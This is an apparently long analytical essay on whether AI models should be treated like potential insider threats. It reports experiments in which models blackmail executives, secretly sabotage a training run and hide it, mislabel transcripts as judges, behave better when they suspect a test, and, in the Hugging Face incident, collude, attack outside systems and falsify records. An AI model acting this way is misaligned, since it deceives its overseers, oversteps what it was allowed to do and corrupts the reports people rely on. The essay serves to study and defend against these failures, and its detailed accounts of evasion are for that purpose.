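Direct orders helped only partly. When both pressures were present, telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37% of runs and its leaking rate from 96% to 75%. The leaking rate also depended on the model's assigned goal. Across eight goals, it ranged from 2% for putting ethical principles first to 84% for promoting individual autonomy.

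These percentages are weak evidence of how often a working email assistant would blackmail someone. Anthropic repeatedly rewrote the scenarios to get two Claude models to misbehave, closed off the honest alternatives, and put the important clues close together, which may have prompted the models to use them. It knew of no such case in real use. But the study does show that behaviour can change almost completely with the situation, even when the model and its access stay the same.

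### When the model thought the situation was real

A model might blackmail a fictional executive because it recognises that the scenario is a test or a story. To examine this, Anthropic ran the blackmail scenario 500 times with Claude Opus 4, instructing the model to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or in real use.

| What the model wrote | Share of runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
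| This is real | 21.4% (107 runs) | 55.1% (about 59 runs) |
| This is an evaluation | 64.8% (324 runs) | 6.5% (about 21 runs) |
| No conclusion | 13.8% (69 runs) | Not reported |

The model blackmailed less often when it said it was in a test, which is evidence against the idea that it was only playing along with an obvious one. The simplest reading is that the model behaves better when it thinks someone is examining it, so tests would understate the danger.

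However, the model, rather than the researchers, classified runs as real, and whatever led it to do so may also have made blackmail more likely. What it wrote may also not reflect the process that determined its action. The experiment is a good reason to distrust a test that finds no misbehaviour in a model that can recognise tests, but it does not show how the model would behave in an actual company.

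### Why later models stopped blackmailing

Anthropic's later models do much better on this test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced the blackmail mainly to a gap in the training of the Claude 4 models. Their training in good behaviour had consisted almost entirely of chat, without examples of a model using tools such as email. The researchers think that in the unfamiliar setting, the models fell back on what they absorbed from their original training text, including science fiction about machines that turn on people. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the script gave it a name other than Claude.

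On this account, the models' good conduct in chat was a habit they had been taught in that setting but not in the other. It was neither a cover nor a sign of general good character.

Training Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples in which a model resisted similar temptations to do wrong only reduced its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%, and more such examples lowered it to about 1%. Training on conversations in which the model gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well with about 1/28 as much text.

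Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on temptations like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations very unlike that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such temptations and scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests. Kutasov and colleagues warned that this 0% covers only the situations they test, and they could not rule out others in which Opus 4.5 would do serious harm on its own initiative.

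Some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour apparently depended on recognising that it was being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment in which researchers suppressed the model's internal signals that it was in a test. Its blackmail rate on the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%, which is still far below the rates of the 2025 models.

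### Secret sabotage of a research project

Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in newer models from six developers. An AI "auditor" ran each simulation and played the human characters. The researchers revised the most promising scenarios, then ran them 20 times per model.

One scenario was set in a fictional research project at Google DeepMind, with the model under test as the main research agent. The team planned to train another model in a way that would remove some of its capacity for introspection. In the message history, the agent had objected twice that this might prevent the other model from withdrawing its consent, and the project leader had overruled it.

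In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the work so that training would not change the target features, then reported that everything had gone normally. When the project leader asked specific questions about the run, the model admitted what it had done. It later wrote that it "actively hid" its actions "to avoid detection".

| Model | Secret sabotage | Open but unauthorised interference |
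|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 runs | 8 of 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Ten other models together | 0 of 200 | 70 of 200 |

This is one of the clearest laboratory examples of betrayal for another goal. The agent knew that its superiors had made a decision, worked against its assigned task, and hid what it did. Most models did not go that far. The ten that never sabotaged in secret still interfered in about a third of their runs, for instance by putting the job on hold, but they told the team.

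However, the scenario supplied much of the motive by presenting the objections as the agent's own earlier views. The samples are also small. With 11 cases in 20 runs, the standard 95% confidence interval for Gemini's true rate is about 34% to 74%. A model with no cases in 20 runs could still have a true rate as high as 16%. The researchers developed the scenario largely against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so it may have missed weaknesses in other models.

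Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model. It sabotaged in secret in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. The difference is too small to show that suspecting a test caused or prevented sabotage.

### When a judge has a stake in the verdict

AI companies increasingly use one model to grade another. Lynch and colleagues gave various models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction, such as an order to help with mass surveillance, on ethical grounds. They asked each model whether Claude had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no.

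The researchers then changed one sentence about how the judge's answer would be used. In one version, training would discourage whatever the judge labelled as disobedience, so an accurate label would make future models less likely to refuse. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of these cases. When the sentence said that training would discourage whatever the judge labelled as obedience, the error rate fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 74.4% and 3.3%.

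Because the transcripts and the correct answer stayed the same, the change in the errors must have come from the stated consequence. That makes this experiment more informative about motive than a dramatic story with many variables. Nobody outside the government can make a similar comparison for Montes, between her reports on Cuba and the ones she would have written if she had not cared about the result.

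Some of the errors came from ambiguity, as judges sometimes argued that a justified refusal counted as obeying Anthropic's own rules. With a stricter definition, Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in only 6.7% of cases, but it gave no valid label in 75.6%, mostly because it refused to judge. Unlike a false label, which enters the data as if it were true, an open refusal lets the operator know that something is wrong.

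The researchers also tried the original definition with an explicit option to decline. Mythos Preview still gave a false label in 4.4% of cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 26.7%. These cases most resemble selective betrayal, because the judge could have honestly declined. The transcripts in both experiments concerned causes that Claude models tend to defend, so the lower error rates of other companies' models (1.1% to 14.4% in the original version) do not show that those models would be impartial on every topic.

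This counts as betrayal even if the operator was wrong. Many people would sympathise with a judge that wanted future models to refuse mass surveillance. But an operator who relies on the judge's labels needs them to be accurate and needs to be able to tell when the judge objects.

### Obedient models can do harm too

A model can do harm without acting against its operator. In another of the simulations, a company founder asked the model to help hide a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself from investors. Lynch and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 altered or created misleading company records in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 did so in 13, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. The models that tampered with the records were obeying the user, so this was neither overreach nor betrayal.

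In some other runs, GPT-5.5 acted against the founder by warning the investors from his laptop. It did this to protect his victims, but he had not authorised the action or set that goal. A company that measured only disobedience would count these runs as failures and the successful cover-ups as good behaviour.

In a simulation where an AI company was misreporting a safety result, models sent or posted confidential information outside the company without permission in only nine of 260 runs across 13 models, or about 3.5%. That count excludes subtler influence. In an earlier run, the company's system blocked an email from Claude Opus 4.5 to outside auditors. The model then helped a hesitant employee word a question about the result for a message channel shared with researchers at other companies.

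### Can training confine a fault to one kind of situation?

Models in the simulated companies acted against their operators, but these simulations are little help in explaining how a model could develop a fault in only one area. Fine-tuning experiments, which train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, are more useful for this.

In 2025 Jan Betley and others fine-tuned models on code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then behaved badly in general, giving toxic answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread of a narrow fault "emergent misalignment." The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model. Training on secure code, or on flawed code that users had requested for teaching, did not produce it.

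This is evidence that a model's good and bad conduct are not neatly separated. If one fault always spread to the rest of a model's behavior, a selectively disloyal model would be hard to produce, and a few general questions would expose it.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *Conditional misalignment*, that the separation can appear after all. They trained models on the harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, which is closer to what would happen if a few bad examples slipped into a company's training data. They then asked the models general questions, with and without a feature that resembled the harmful examples.

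| Training | Harmful answers, ordinary questions | Harmful answers, questions resembling the training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions about fish or the sea |
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, the rest helpful chat | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o: 90% insecure code, the rest helpful chat | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |
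| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | Near 0% | 0.41% |

For example, a model trained on the recipes gave no harmful answers when asked how to make money quickly, but gave them 4.3% of the time when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. For the models trained on insecure code, the cue was often just an instruction to format the answer like code. The third row is the most striking, because a model trained on 90% bad data still looked almost harmless on the standard questions.

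The last row shows a more encouraging result: further training on good examples removed nearly all of the problem, including most of the behavior the cue had triggered. The teaching cue that affected GPT-4.1 hardly affected GPT-4o.

Something similar has appeared in training closer to what a company does. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic on reward hacking, where a model learns to score well without doing the intended task. After further training meant to correct it, the model remained misaligned, but only in some contexts. MacDiarmid and others substantially reduced the spread of misalignment by telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. In smaller experiments with the same remedy, Dubiński and colleagues found that the instruction could become a cue for misalignment. When they repeated it later, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned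 answers about 12% to 22% of the time, depending on whose answers they had trained it on.

Researchers can also plant a hidden behaviour deliberately. In another experiment, Betley and others trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary answers and 90 that were individually harmless but together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The model normally behaved well and said it was ChatGPT. When a question included the formatting instruction that had accompanied the 90 answers, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time.

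Training can lead a model to give bad advice even when it includes no bad examples. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (September 2026), Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues trained four small open models only on advice that was sensible in its original context. For example, a model might learn that researchers should keep their data so that others can check the results. When asked later about a mobile app, it might recommend keeping users' private data too.

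| Training examples | Test questions | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing farm animals by sex | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Users' privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Descriptions of dangerous acts, such as animals jumping from cliffs | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

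The same models gave bad answers at most 2% of the time on the general questions that researchers use to detect emergent misalignment. Adding general safety examples to the training did not reliably help, even at four times the amount of the original data. Adding examples from the affected area did help, but a developer would first have to know which area was affected.

Bakman and colleagues traced the fault to how the models represent questions internally. The models represent a question about an app's data similarly to one about research data, so training that changes the response to one also changes the response to the other. Rewording the questions weakened the effect but did not remove it.

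These fine-tuned models gave bad answers to questions, but none was pursuing a task beyond its limits or working for another side. They show that context-dependent misalignment is possible and that general tests can miss it. But the sabotage of a research project required a plan and concealment, and neither the fish recipes nor the advice about data shows how a model would come to plan sabotage or hide it.

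### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident of 2026 began in an ordinary evaluation on 8 July, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to work separately, and some had mistakenly been given exercises with no solution. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next.

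About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

The 1,200 agents were a small minority, at most 6% if "tens of thousands" means 20,000 or more. The others deserve little credit, since most of them may never have found the message board. More than half of the agents that found it and took part went on to attack. The combination of an impossible task and other agents trying to cheat seems to have mattered a great deal.

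Agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could make it pass them, according to a summary under the same title by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. Others wanted answers to their exercises, or passwords and computing resources that the group could share. Early coverage emphasized a different motive, with The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describing a break-in to steal the solutions.

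Most of this is better described as overreach. The agents were trying to pass the exercise that OpenAI had set them, and there is no sign that they had a grudge against Hugging Face or a separate plan for what they took. In Planned Obsolescence, another of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot". A reader there suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete the task, and that hiding information became a useful way to do it.

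But that description fits only loosely. OpenAI wanted to measure how well the agents could hack, and a false pass would have defeated that purpose, so the agents were pursuing the score in a way that undermined the task. Some also deliberately risked or gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the group, which goes beyond trying too hard at their own assignment.

The agents also tried to hide evidence. The investigators found small, easily noticed falsifications in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 records they examined. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had obtained their answers. Greenblatt reported that they only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. But anyone at OpenAI who relied on the scores would still have been misled.

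A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong highlighted a case from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in which one agent refused to take part. The agent had worked out what another was probably doing to Hugging Face and called it "malicious". So the situation did not force every agent to join, although most of those on the board did.

The findings have important limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. The records were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They also excluded related events before and after that week, including agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training since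 May. Most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI model and only about 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol, so the findings may not apply to the models most people use.

According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat. METR wants companies to investigate the "motives" behind the most serious cases and how training produced them. Without those investigations, it is unclear how many of the incidents were overreach and how many were something worse.

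In a smaller incident outside any test, an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used charting program, after he rejected its code. Lynch and colleagues describe the attack as an attempt to force him to change his mind. The agent was pressuring a stranger to get its work accepted, so its method resembled the blackmail of Kyle, but its aim was closer to overreach.

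## Should a mostly cooperative AI model be treated as a potential insider?

A bank that requires two employees to open its vault does so because of what the vault holds, not because it suspects either of them of theft. People who want operators to treat AI models as potential insiders mostly reason the same way, from what a model can access rather than from anything it has done. Sceptics think the comparison brings in a suspicion that suits humans, who have debts and grudges, much better than it suits trained software.

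### The argument from access

In a June 2026 memorandum, Pistillo and colleagues start with the access the US government has already given AI models. They report that the Pentagon runs AI models on classified networks and that its general AI platform, GenAI.mil, has more than 1.3 million users. Staff can use the platform to build agents that work with some of the department's most sensitive unclassified data.

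They then match what models have done in experiments with what the rules already forbid employees to do. A model that secretly reported its operator to a newspaper and included classified papers would be leaking. One that copied itself to an outside computer might be stealing government property. Lying about its actions or quietly gaining access to a restricted tool would not always be an insider offence, but either could make another offence more harmful and harder to discover.

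This argument does not depend on a theory of what goes on inside a model. If a list of sources reaches a hostile government, the people on it are in the same danger whether a person or a model sent it. Pistillo and colleagues add that models may be the greater risk at present, because agencies vet and monitor their staff but have no comparable programme for models.

Pistillo and colleagues' phrase "functionally indistinguishable" is accurate about the damage an insider could do, but much less accurate about how likely that damage is. Two insiders with the same access can do the same harm, but an employer also wants to know how likely each is to do it, and nobody has a reliable figure for models. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a model that misbehaves in a controlled test will not necessarily misbehave in use. Yet they conclude that models themselves, and not only the risks they pose,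 have become indistinguishable from human personnel. Their own recommendations imply a difference, since they want agencies to tempt models deliberately in realistic settings, which no agency could do with its whole staff.

### Influence without a motive

Graves worries more about influence than theft. In April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said that within a couple of years the agency would build AI "co-workers" into the software its analysts use, partly to help draft key judgements. An AI co-worker would choose which reports an analyst sees. Graves's closest human comparison is Kim Philby, who could influence what British and American intelligence believed about the Soviet Union.

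She also uses a case without a traitor. Before the October 1973 war, Israeli intelligence had reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations but discounted them because it assumed Egypt would not attack without air superiority. A model could absorb a similar assumption from its training text and repeat it in every brief it wrote. Analysts reading the briefs would then reason carefully from a distorted selection of the evidence.

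Graves therefore thinks access, discretion and opacity are enough to raise a counterintelligence question, even if a model has no human motive such as greed or resentment. But her argument is broad enough to include failures like Israel's in 1973, which was a mistake of analysis. Better analysts would have been a more obvious remedy than more counterintelligence officers. Counterintelligence is more useful after a fault is discovered, because its officers are used to asking what else an unreliable person had handled.

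### Does training have an adversary?

Three years earlier, AI researcher Quintin Pope's *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) had objected to thinking about AI in terms of security at all. Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, recommends a "security mindset", which roughly means assuming that any flaw in a plan will eventually cause a disaster, as it would if an enemy were looking for it.

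Pope argued that in computer security, a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers adapt to it. There is no attacker in training, where a developer adjusts the numbers inside a model step by step so that its answers score better. This procedure does not change to defeat a method that worked last time. So a method that gives models good values 99% of the time should stay about that reliable, which he considered very close to a full solution.

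He also thought machine learning was too strange for intuitions from security to apply. A model usually still works after researchers swap neighbouring layers or double its size, whereas swapping two steps of an encryption procedure usually produces nonsense or a serious weakness.

Pope argued that a model need not resist every temptation to be called good. He pointed out that enough pain or hunger could make any decent person behave badly. He judged a person or a model by whether they move towards such situations or away from them. In 2023, clever users could get forbidden answers out of ChatGPT, but it did not steer ordinary conversations in that direction itself.

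Pope's objection is about how to train a model, whereas an operator has to decide what to do with a model that somebody else has trained. Pope accepts that some users will attack a model once it is in use, and that a sufficiently misaligned model would itself be an adversary. He wants developers to concentrate on not creating one. He ridicules the security mindset as a way of raising children, but parents who trust a child's character still lock up medicine. Someone could likewise agree with Pope about training and still restrict what the finished model can reach.

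Pope's 99% figure means that 99 out of 100 attempts would produce a model with good values. This is different from a developer finding that one model behaves well in 99% of tested situations. That model's failures in the other 1% may not be random. In the fine-tuning experiments with insecure code, the bad answers were concentrated in questions that resembled the training.

Later evidence supports both sides. Anthropic's newer models largely stopped blackmailing people in the company's tests after it changed their training, which fits Pope's view that a good method keeps working. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 got round their isolation from one another without any user urging them to, which is closer to steering towards trouble than anything Pope described in ChatGPT.

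Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a related complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares rely on parables and analogies to argue that advanced AI would kill everyone. All three are founders of the AI company Mechanize, so they have an interest in the answer. Their complaint is still a fair warning about comparing AI models to spies, because Philby's life can't show how a particular model behaves. It applies less to Graves and to Pistillo and colleagues, who cite experiments and make much smaller claims.

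### How a model differs from a spy

The most obvious difference between human spies and AI models is motive. Money or resentment was the main motive for most of the spies in Herbig's study. A model has no debts and no career to be bitter about, which is a reason to trust it. But models in experiments have sabotaged work and given false labels without those motives. Their misconduct may also be harder to trace. Investigators singled out Ames by matching his bank deposits to his lunches with a Soviet official, but a model that slants its summaries receives no payments to trace.

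An AI model's access is potentially more dangerous than a human insider's, but easier to restrict. Montes could take out only what she could memorise, and Hanssen needed years to pass on his 6,000 pages. An agent can copy that much text in moments, before anyone notices. But an operator can also withdraw an agent's access after every task without an argument. Moving a person takes longer. In February 1985 the CIA's counterintelligence staff recommended a less sensitive post for Ames, but he was still in his old one that June, when he handed over the names.

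A human spy usually needs an outside recruiter or buyer, and many are caught at this stage. Nathan Laatsch exposed himself as soon as he went looking for one. A model can sabotage a project without contacting anybody, so its operator has one less chance to catch it. Outsiders can also recruit a model more easily. Cuban intelligence spent months bringing Montes in, whereas an outsider may be able to redirect an AI agent by putting instructions in a web page or email that it reads. The effect may end with the task, but the outsider can easily try again thousands of times. This is a reason for caution even if the model has no bad goals of its own.

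Ames's colleagues did not share his disposition, but when a company runs 10,000 copies of a model, they all have the same training and probably the same weaknesses. If one copy would hide a mistake in a certain situation, the others probably would too, so a second copy is a poor choice to check the first. Copies can still act differently, as when only some of the agents that learned of the attack on Hugging Face joined it, but identical training makes failures more likely to occur together. The advantage is that a test of one copy is evidence about all of them, and a developer who corrects a fault can correct it in every copy.

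Being able to repeat tests is a strong reason to trust models, provided that someone runs the tests. Researchers routinely put a model through the same temptation a hundred times, changing one detail and wiping its memory after each attempt, which no employer could have done with Montes.

Inspecting a model's internal activity also has no real human equivalent. A model processes information as patterns of numbers, and Anthropic's method, Natural Language Autoencoders, translates some of these patterns into ordinary words. Graves describes a case in which Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task. The translation suggested that the model was working out how to avoid detection, which its visible answer did not show. The method is partial and can be wrong, but the CIA had nothing like it for Ames. Graves argues that an agency that could inspect a model and chooses not to will struggle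 to defend that choice.

Both advantages are weaker if a model realises it is being tested. An operator can disguise a test of a model as ordinary work, whereas an officer always knows when he is taking a polygraph. But models have become good at recognising tests, and in the blackmail experiment Claude Opus 4 behaved much better when it wrote that it was being tested. Graves reports that, judging by the internal translations, two later Claude models took situations for tests more often than they said in their answers. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but it still has some value, especially if researchers have also checked the model's internal activity.

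Because of these differences, how much an operator checks matters more with a model than with a person. An operator who runs realistic tests and inspects the results can learn things about a model that the CIA could never have learned about Ames. But if the operator relies on the model's good record in daily work, they know less about it than the CIA knew about Ames, because his colleagues had met his wife and seen his house, and a model has no life outside work for anyone to observe.

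### What a million good tasks can prove

Suppose an AI agent has completed a million ordinary tasks, such as sorting emails and booking travel, and its operator has found no betrayal. The operator can calculate how high the true rate of betrayal could be before this record would be surprising.

Let p be the chance of betrayal in one task. If the tasks are independent, the chance of a million clean ones is (1 − p) multiplied by itself a million times, which is very close to e^(−1,000,000p). Statisticians commonly look for the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

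- e^(−1,000,000p) = 0.05
- 1,000,000p = 3.0
- p = 3 per million

If a model completes a million trials without a betrayal, the operator can be fairly confident that its betrayal rate is below 3 per million. The general shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean trials. A rate of 3 per million is impressive for a single assistant, but if copies of the model carry out a billion such tasks a year, it would still mean 3,000 betrayals.

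The bound applies only to tasks of the kind in the sample. The table divides an invented agent's record into three kinds of work.

| Kind of task | Tasks completed | Betrayals found | Highest rate that fits the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary office work | 1,000,000 | 0 | 3 per million |
| Handling a complaint about the agent itself | 3,000 | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Learning that another model will replace it | 0 | 0 | Any rate at all |

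A model that meets the bound in the last row can still have a serious fault. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive in 86% of runs when it faced only the threat of replacement. A model might do so at the same rate in real use but meet such a situation only once in 10 million tasks. Its overall rate of betrayal would be 0.086 per million, far below the bound, and it would have an e^(−0.086), or about 92%, chance of completing a million tasks without blackmailing anyone. A harmless model would do so 100% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.92 and a million clean tasks are almost no evidence against this fault. Over a billion tasks, the faulty model would meet the situation about 100 times and blackmail someone in about 86 of them.

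Creating a rare situation on purpose is a much faster way to learn how a model behaves in it than running more ordinary tasks. After 300 realistic tests with no blackmail, the same shortcut gives an upper bound of 1% on the chance of blackmail in that situation, as long as the model does not treat the tests differently from real use. An attacker outside the company who knows which email triggers the blackmail can also create the situation on purpose, so its rarity in ordinary work is no protection.

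The operator must also be able to recognise a betrayal. If the checks catch half of all betrayals, the bound doubles to 6 per million. If they cannot detect a subtly slanted summary, a million apparently clean summaries put no upper bound on how often the model slants them.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. The company searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly to see whether there were more. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

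Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, but that average doesn't describe any actual kind of task. All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by one outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic had found three of the four in an earlier search of about 141,000 hacking transcripts where Claude might have had internet access. That is one in 47,000, roughly 2,500 times the overall rate.

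The incidents were also not clear betrayals, since the models believed, or at least had been told, that the targets were part of the exercise. A search that begins with signs of internet access would miss a model that quietly slanted its work without going online.

### How Anthropic assesses goals that appear only in some contexts

Developers have to make this kind of judgement before they start using a new model. In its *Risk Report* of August 2026, Anthropic makes different claims about pervasive misalignment, which affects a model's behaviour generally, and misalignment that depends on context.

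| | Pervasive | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Severe misalignment that nobody has found | "Very unlikely" to exist | Expected harm is "low" |
| If it could lead to catastrophe, will safeguards prevent that? | "Somewhat likely" | "Likely" |

In the first row, Anthropic is prepared to claim that a severe general fault probably isn't there, but its main claim about severe faults that appear only in some contexts is about how much harm to expect. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, so the claim could be true even if such faults were fairly common, as long as each did little damage. This is a sensible way to treat a selective betrayer, because an employer with thousands of staff cannot promise that none of them is a spy but can try to limit the damage any one spy could do.

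A plausible explanation for the second row is that a model with a narrow fault is still reliable in other situations, even though a hidden and selective fault sounds harder to guard against. Copies of it could monitor copies that had gone wrong, whereas a pervasively misaligned model might fail both at its work and as a monitor. This works only if the monitoring happens outside the context where the fault appears. Lynch and colleagues found that some Claude models mislabelled transcripts when they had a stake in the result, so a monitor can also have a selective fault.

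Among the limitations of its assessment, Anthropic lists the possibilities that some forms of context-dependent misalignment are harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that its models recognise tests more often than it believes. Each possibility makes the other worse, because a fault that disappears during tests is one that depends on context.

Anthropic's overall estimate of misalignment risk has risen during 2026. In February, its *Risk Report* described context-dependent misalignment as limited and found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. In April, Anthropic judged the risk from Claude Mythos Preview to be very low, though higher than for earlier models. In August, it raised its broad estimate for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release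 stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic has not published probabilities for these ratings, so readers cannot tell how large the increase was.

An outside review gives some support to the August estimate. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, questions the company's method but agrees that the risk is low, according to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though they state that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Because they relied on Anthropic's own account, they could find bad reasoning in it but not problems that Anthropic had failed to notice.

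The assessment also goes out of date quickly. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide on LessWrong, notes that the assessment covers the period up to 15 July 2026, before the release of Claude Opus 5. When Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public that October, it had to tell investors about its weaknesses, and it acknowledged that its monitoring does not cover every use of its models and may miss subtle misbehaviour, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. Companies tend to list every conceivable risk in such filings, but this disclosure matches limitations described in the company's own risk assessment.

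### What operators can borrow from insider programmes

The need-to-know rule applies easily to models. An agent that books travel should have access to a calendar and a payment card, but not to personnel files. Operators can apply the rule far more tightly to an agent than to an employee, because they can grant access for one task and then remove it. The rule protects them least when a task requires broad access, as Ames's job did and as summarising everything an agency knows about a country would.

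Tests should resemble the actual job. Pistillo and colleagues recommend tempting a model in the circumstances where an agency plans to use it. A general test of good character may miss a fault that appears only on one subject, as Montes's did on Cuba. For an agent that summarises intelligence, the operator might supply the same reports twice and change only what the agent is told will happen as a result of its summary. If the summary changes too, that suggests the expected consequences influenced it, which no appraisal of Montes could have revealed about her work.

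Reviews have to be repeated, though perhaps not on a fixed schedule. Graves wants agencies to recheck a model when its training changes, when researchers discover a new kind of failure, or when it takes on a new mission. This suits models better than the five-year reinvestigations used for people. An officer can acquire debts or a new loyalty without his employer doing anything, but a model usually changes because somebody has updated it or given it different instructions, tools or documents, and the operator often knows when that has happened. The danger is that everyone may look less closely after months without trouble, as in the trust trap that CERT's researchers described.

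Pistillo and colleagues also want agencies to decide in advance which behaviours would end a model's access. Hanssen's managers let repeated breaches pass, and an operator who depends on a useful model will be tempted to do the same.

Finally, someone has to be ready to assess the damage. Graves points out that repairing a faulty model does not correct the reports it has already influenced. An agency would need to know which documents each agent had read, which judgements it had helped to write, and who had acted on them. The government took more than three years to finish its damage assessment after it arrested Montes. An assessment of a model could not undo a decision that a president had already made, but it might be faster, because an agency that had kept the original documents could give them to a different model, or to people, and see which conclusions changed.

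### What distrust costs

Checking takes time, and most of what it flags will be innocent. Google DeepMind began treating its own agents as potential insiders in June 2026 and found that most of the events it flagged did not come from adversarial intent, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI agents*. Graves expects the same in intelligence agencies. This is unavoidable when betrayals are rare, and it is also why most people who fail a screening polygraph are loyal.

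There are soon too many transcripts for people to review. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts, the first scan picked out about 2% of them. Spending ten minutes on each of those 9.2 million transcripts would have taken one person about 850 working years. Anthropic used Claude instead, which was practical but meant trusting one copy of a model to report on others. A reviewer of this kind also needs to be checked.

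Tight limits also make agents less useful. An agent that has to ask permission before opening each file may not save any time, and an analyst whose agent can't see half the reporting may reach a worse conclusion than one whose agent can see all of it. If an agency gives the work back to its staff, it takes on the risks of people instead, some of whom leak, spy or send files to the wrong address. To decide fairly, the agency has to compare the model with whoever would otherwise do the job.

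Wrongly suspecting a model does less harm than wrongly suspecting a person. The FBI spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer while looking for the spy who turned out to be Hanssen. An operator who wrongly suspends a model inconveniences its users and may lose some money, but nobody's career or freedom is at stake. Operators can therefore act on weaker evidence than an employer should need to act against an outstanding analyst. They can also switch to another model while they investigate, as long as it does not come from the same training.

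Distrust could still do harm if it leads developers to train away every behaviour that sets off an alarm. An open refusal sets off an alarm, but work that a model quietly does wrong may not, so this training may remove the open refusals first and keep the hidden failures. It would be wiser to treat an open objection as useful information, even when the operator overrules it.

How much checking a model needs depends on its job. A model that corrects the spelling in press releases needs very little, because everything it works on will soon be public and a person can read the result in a minute. Nearly all of these precautions are needed for a model that selects the intelligence behind a warning of war, and copies of the same model might well do both jobs.
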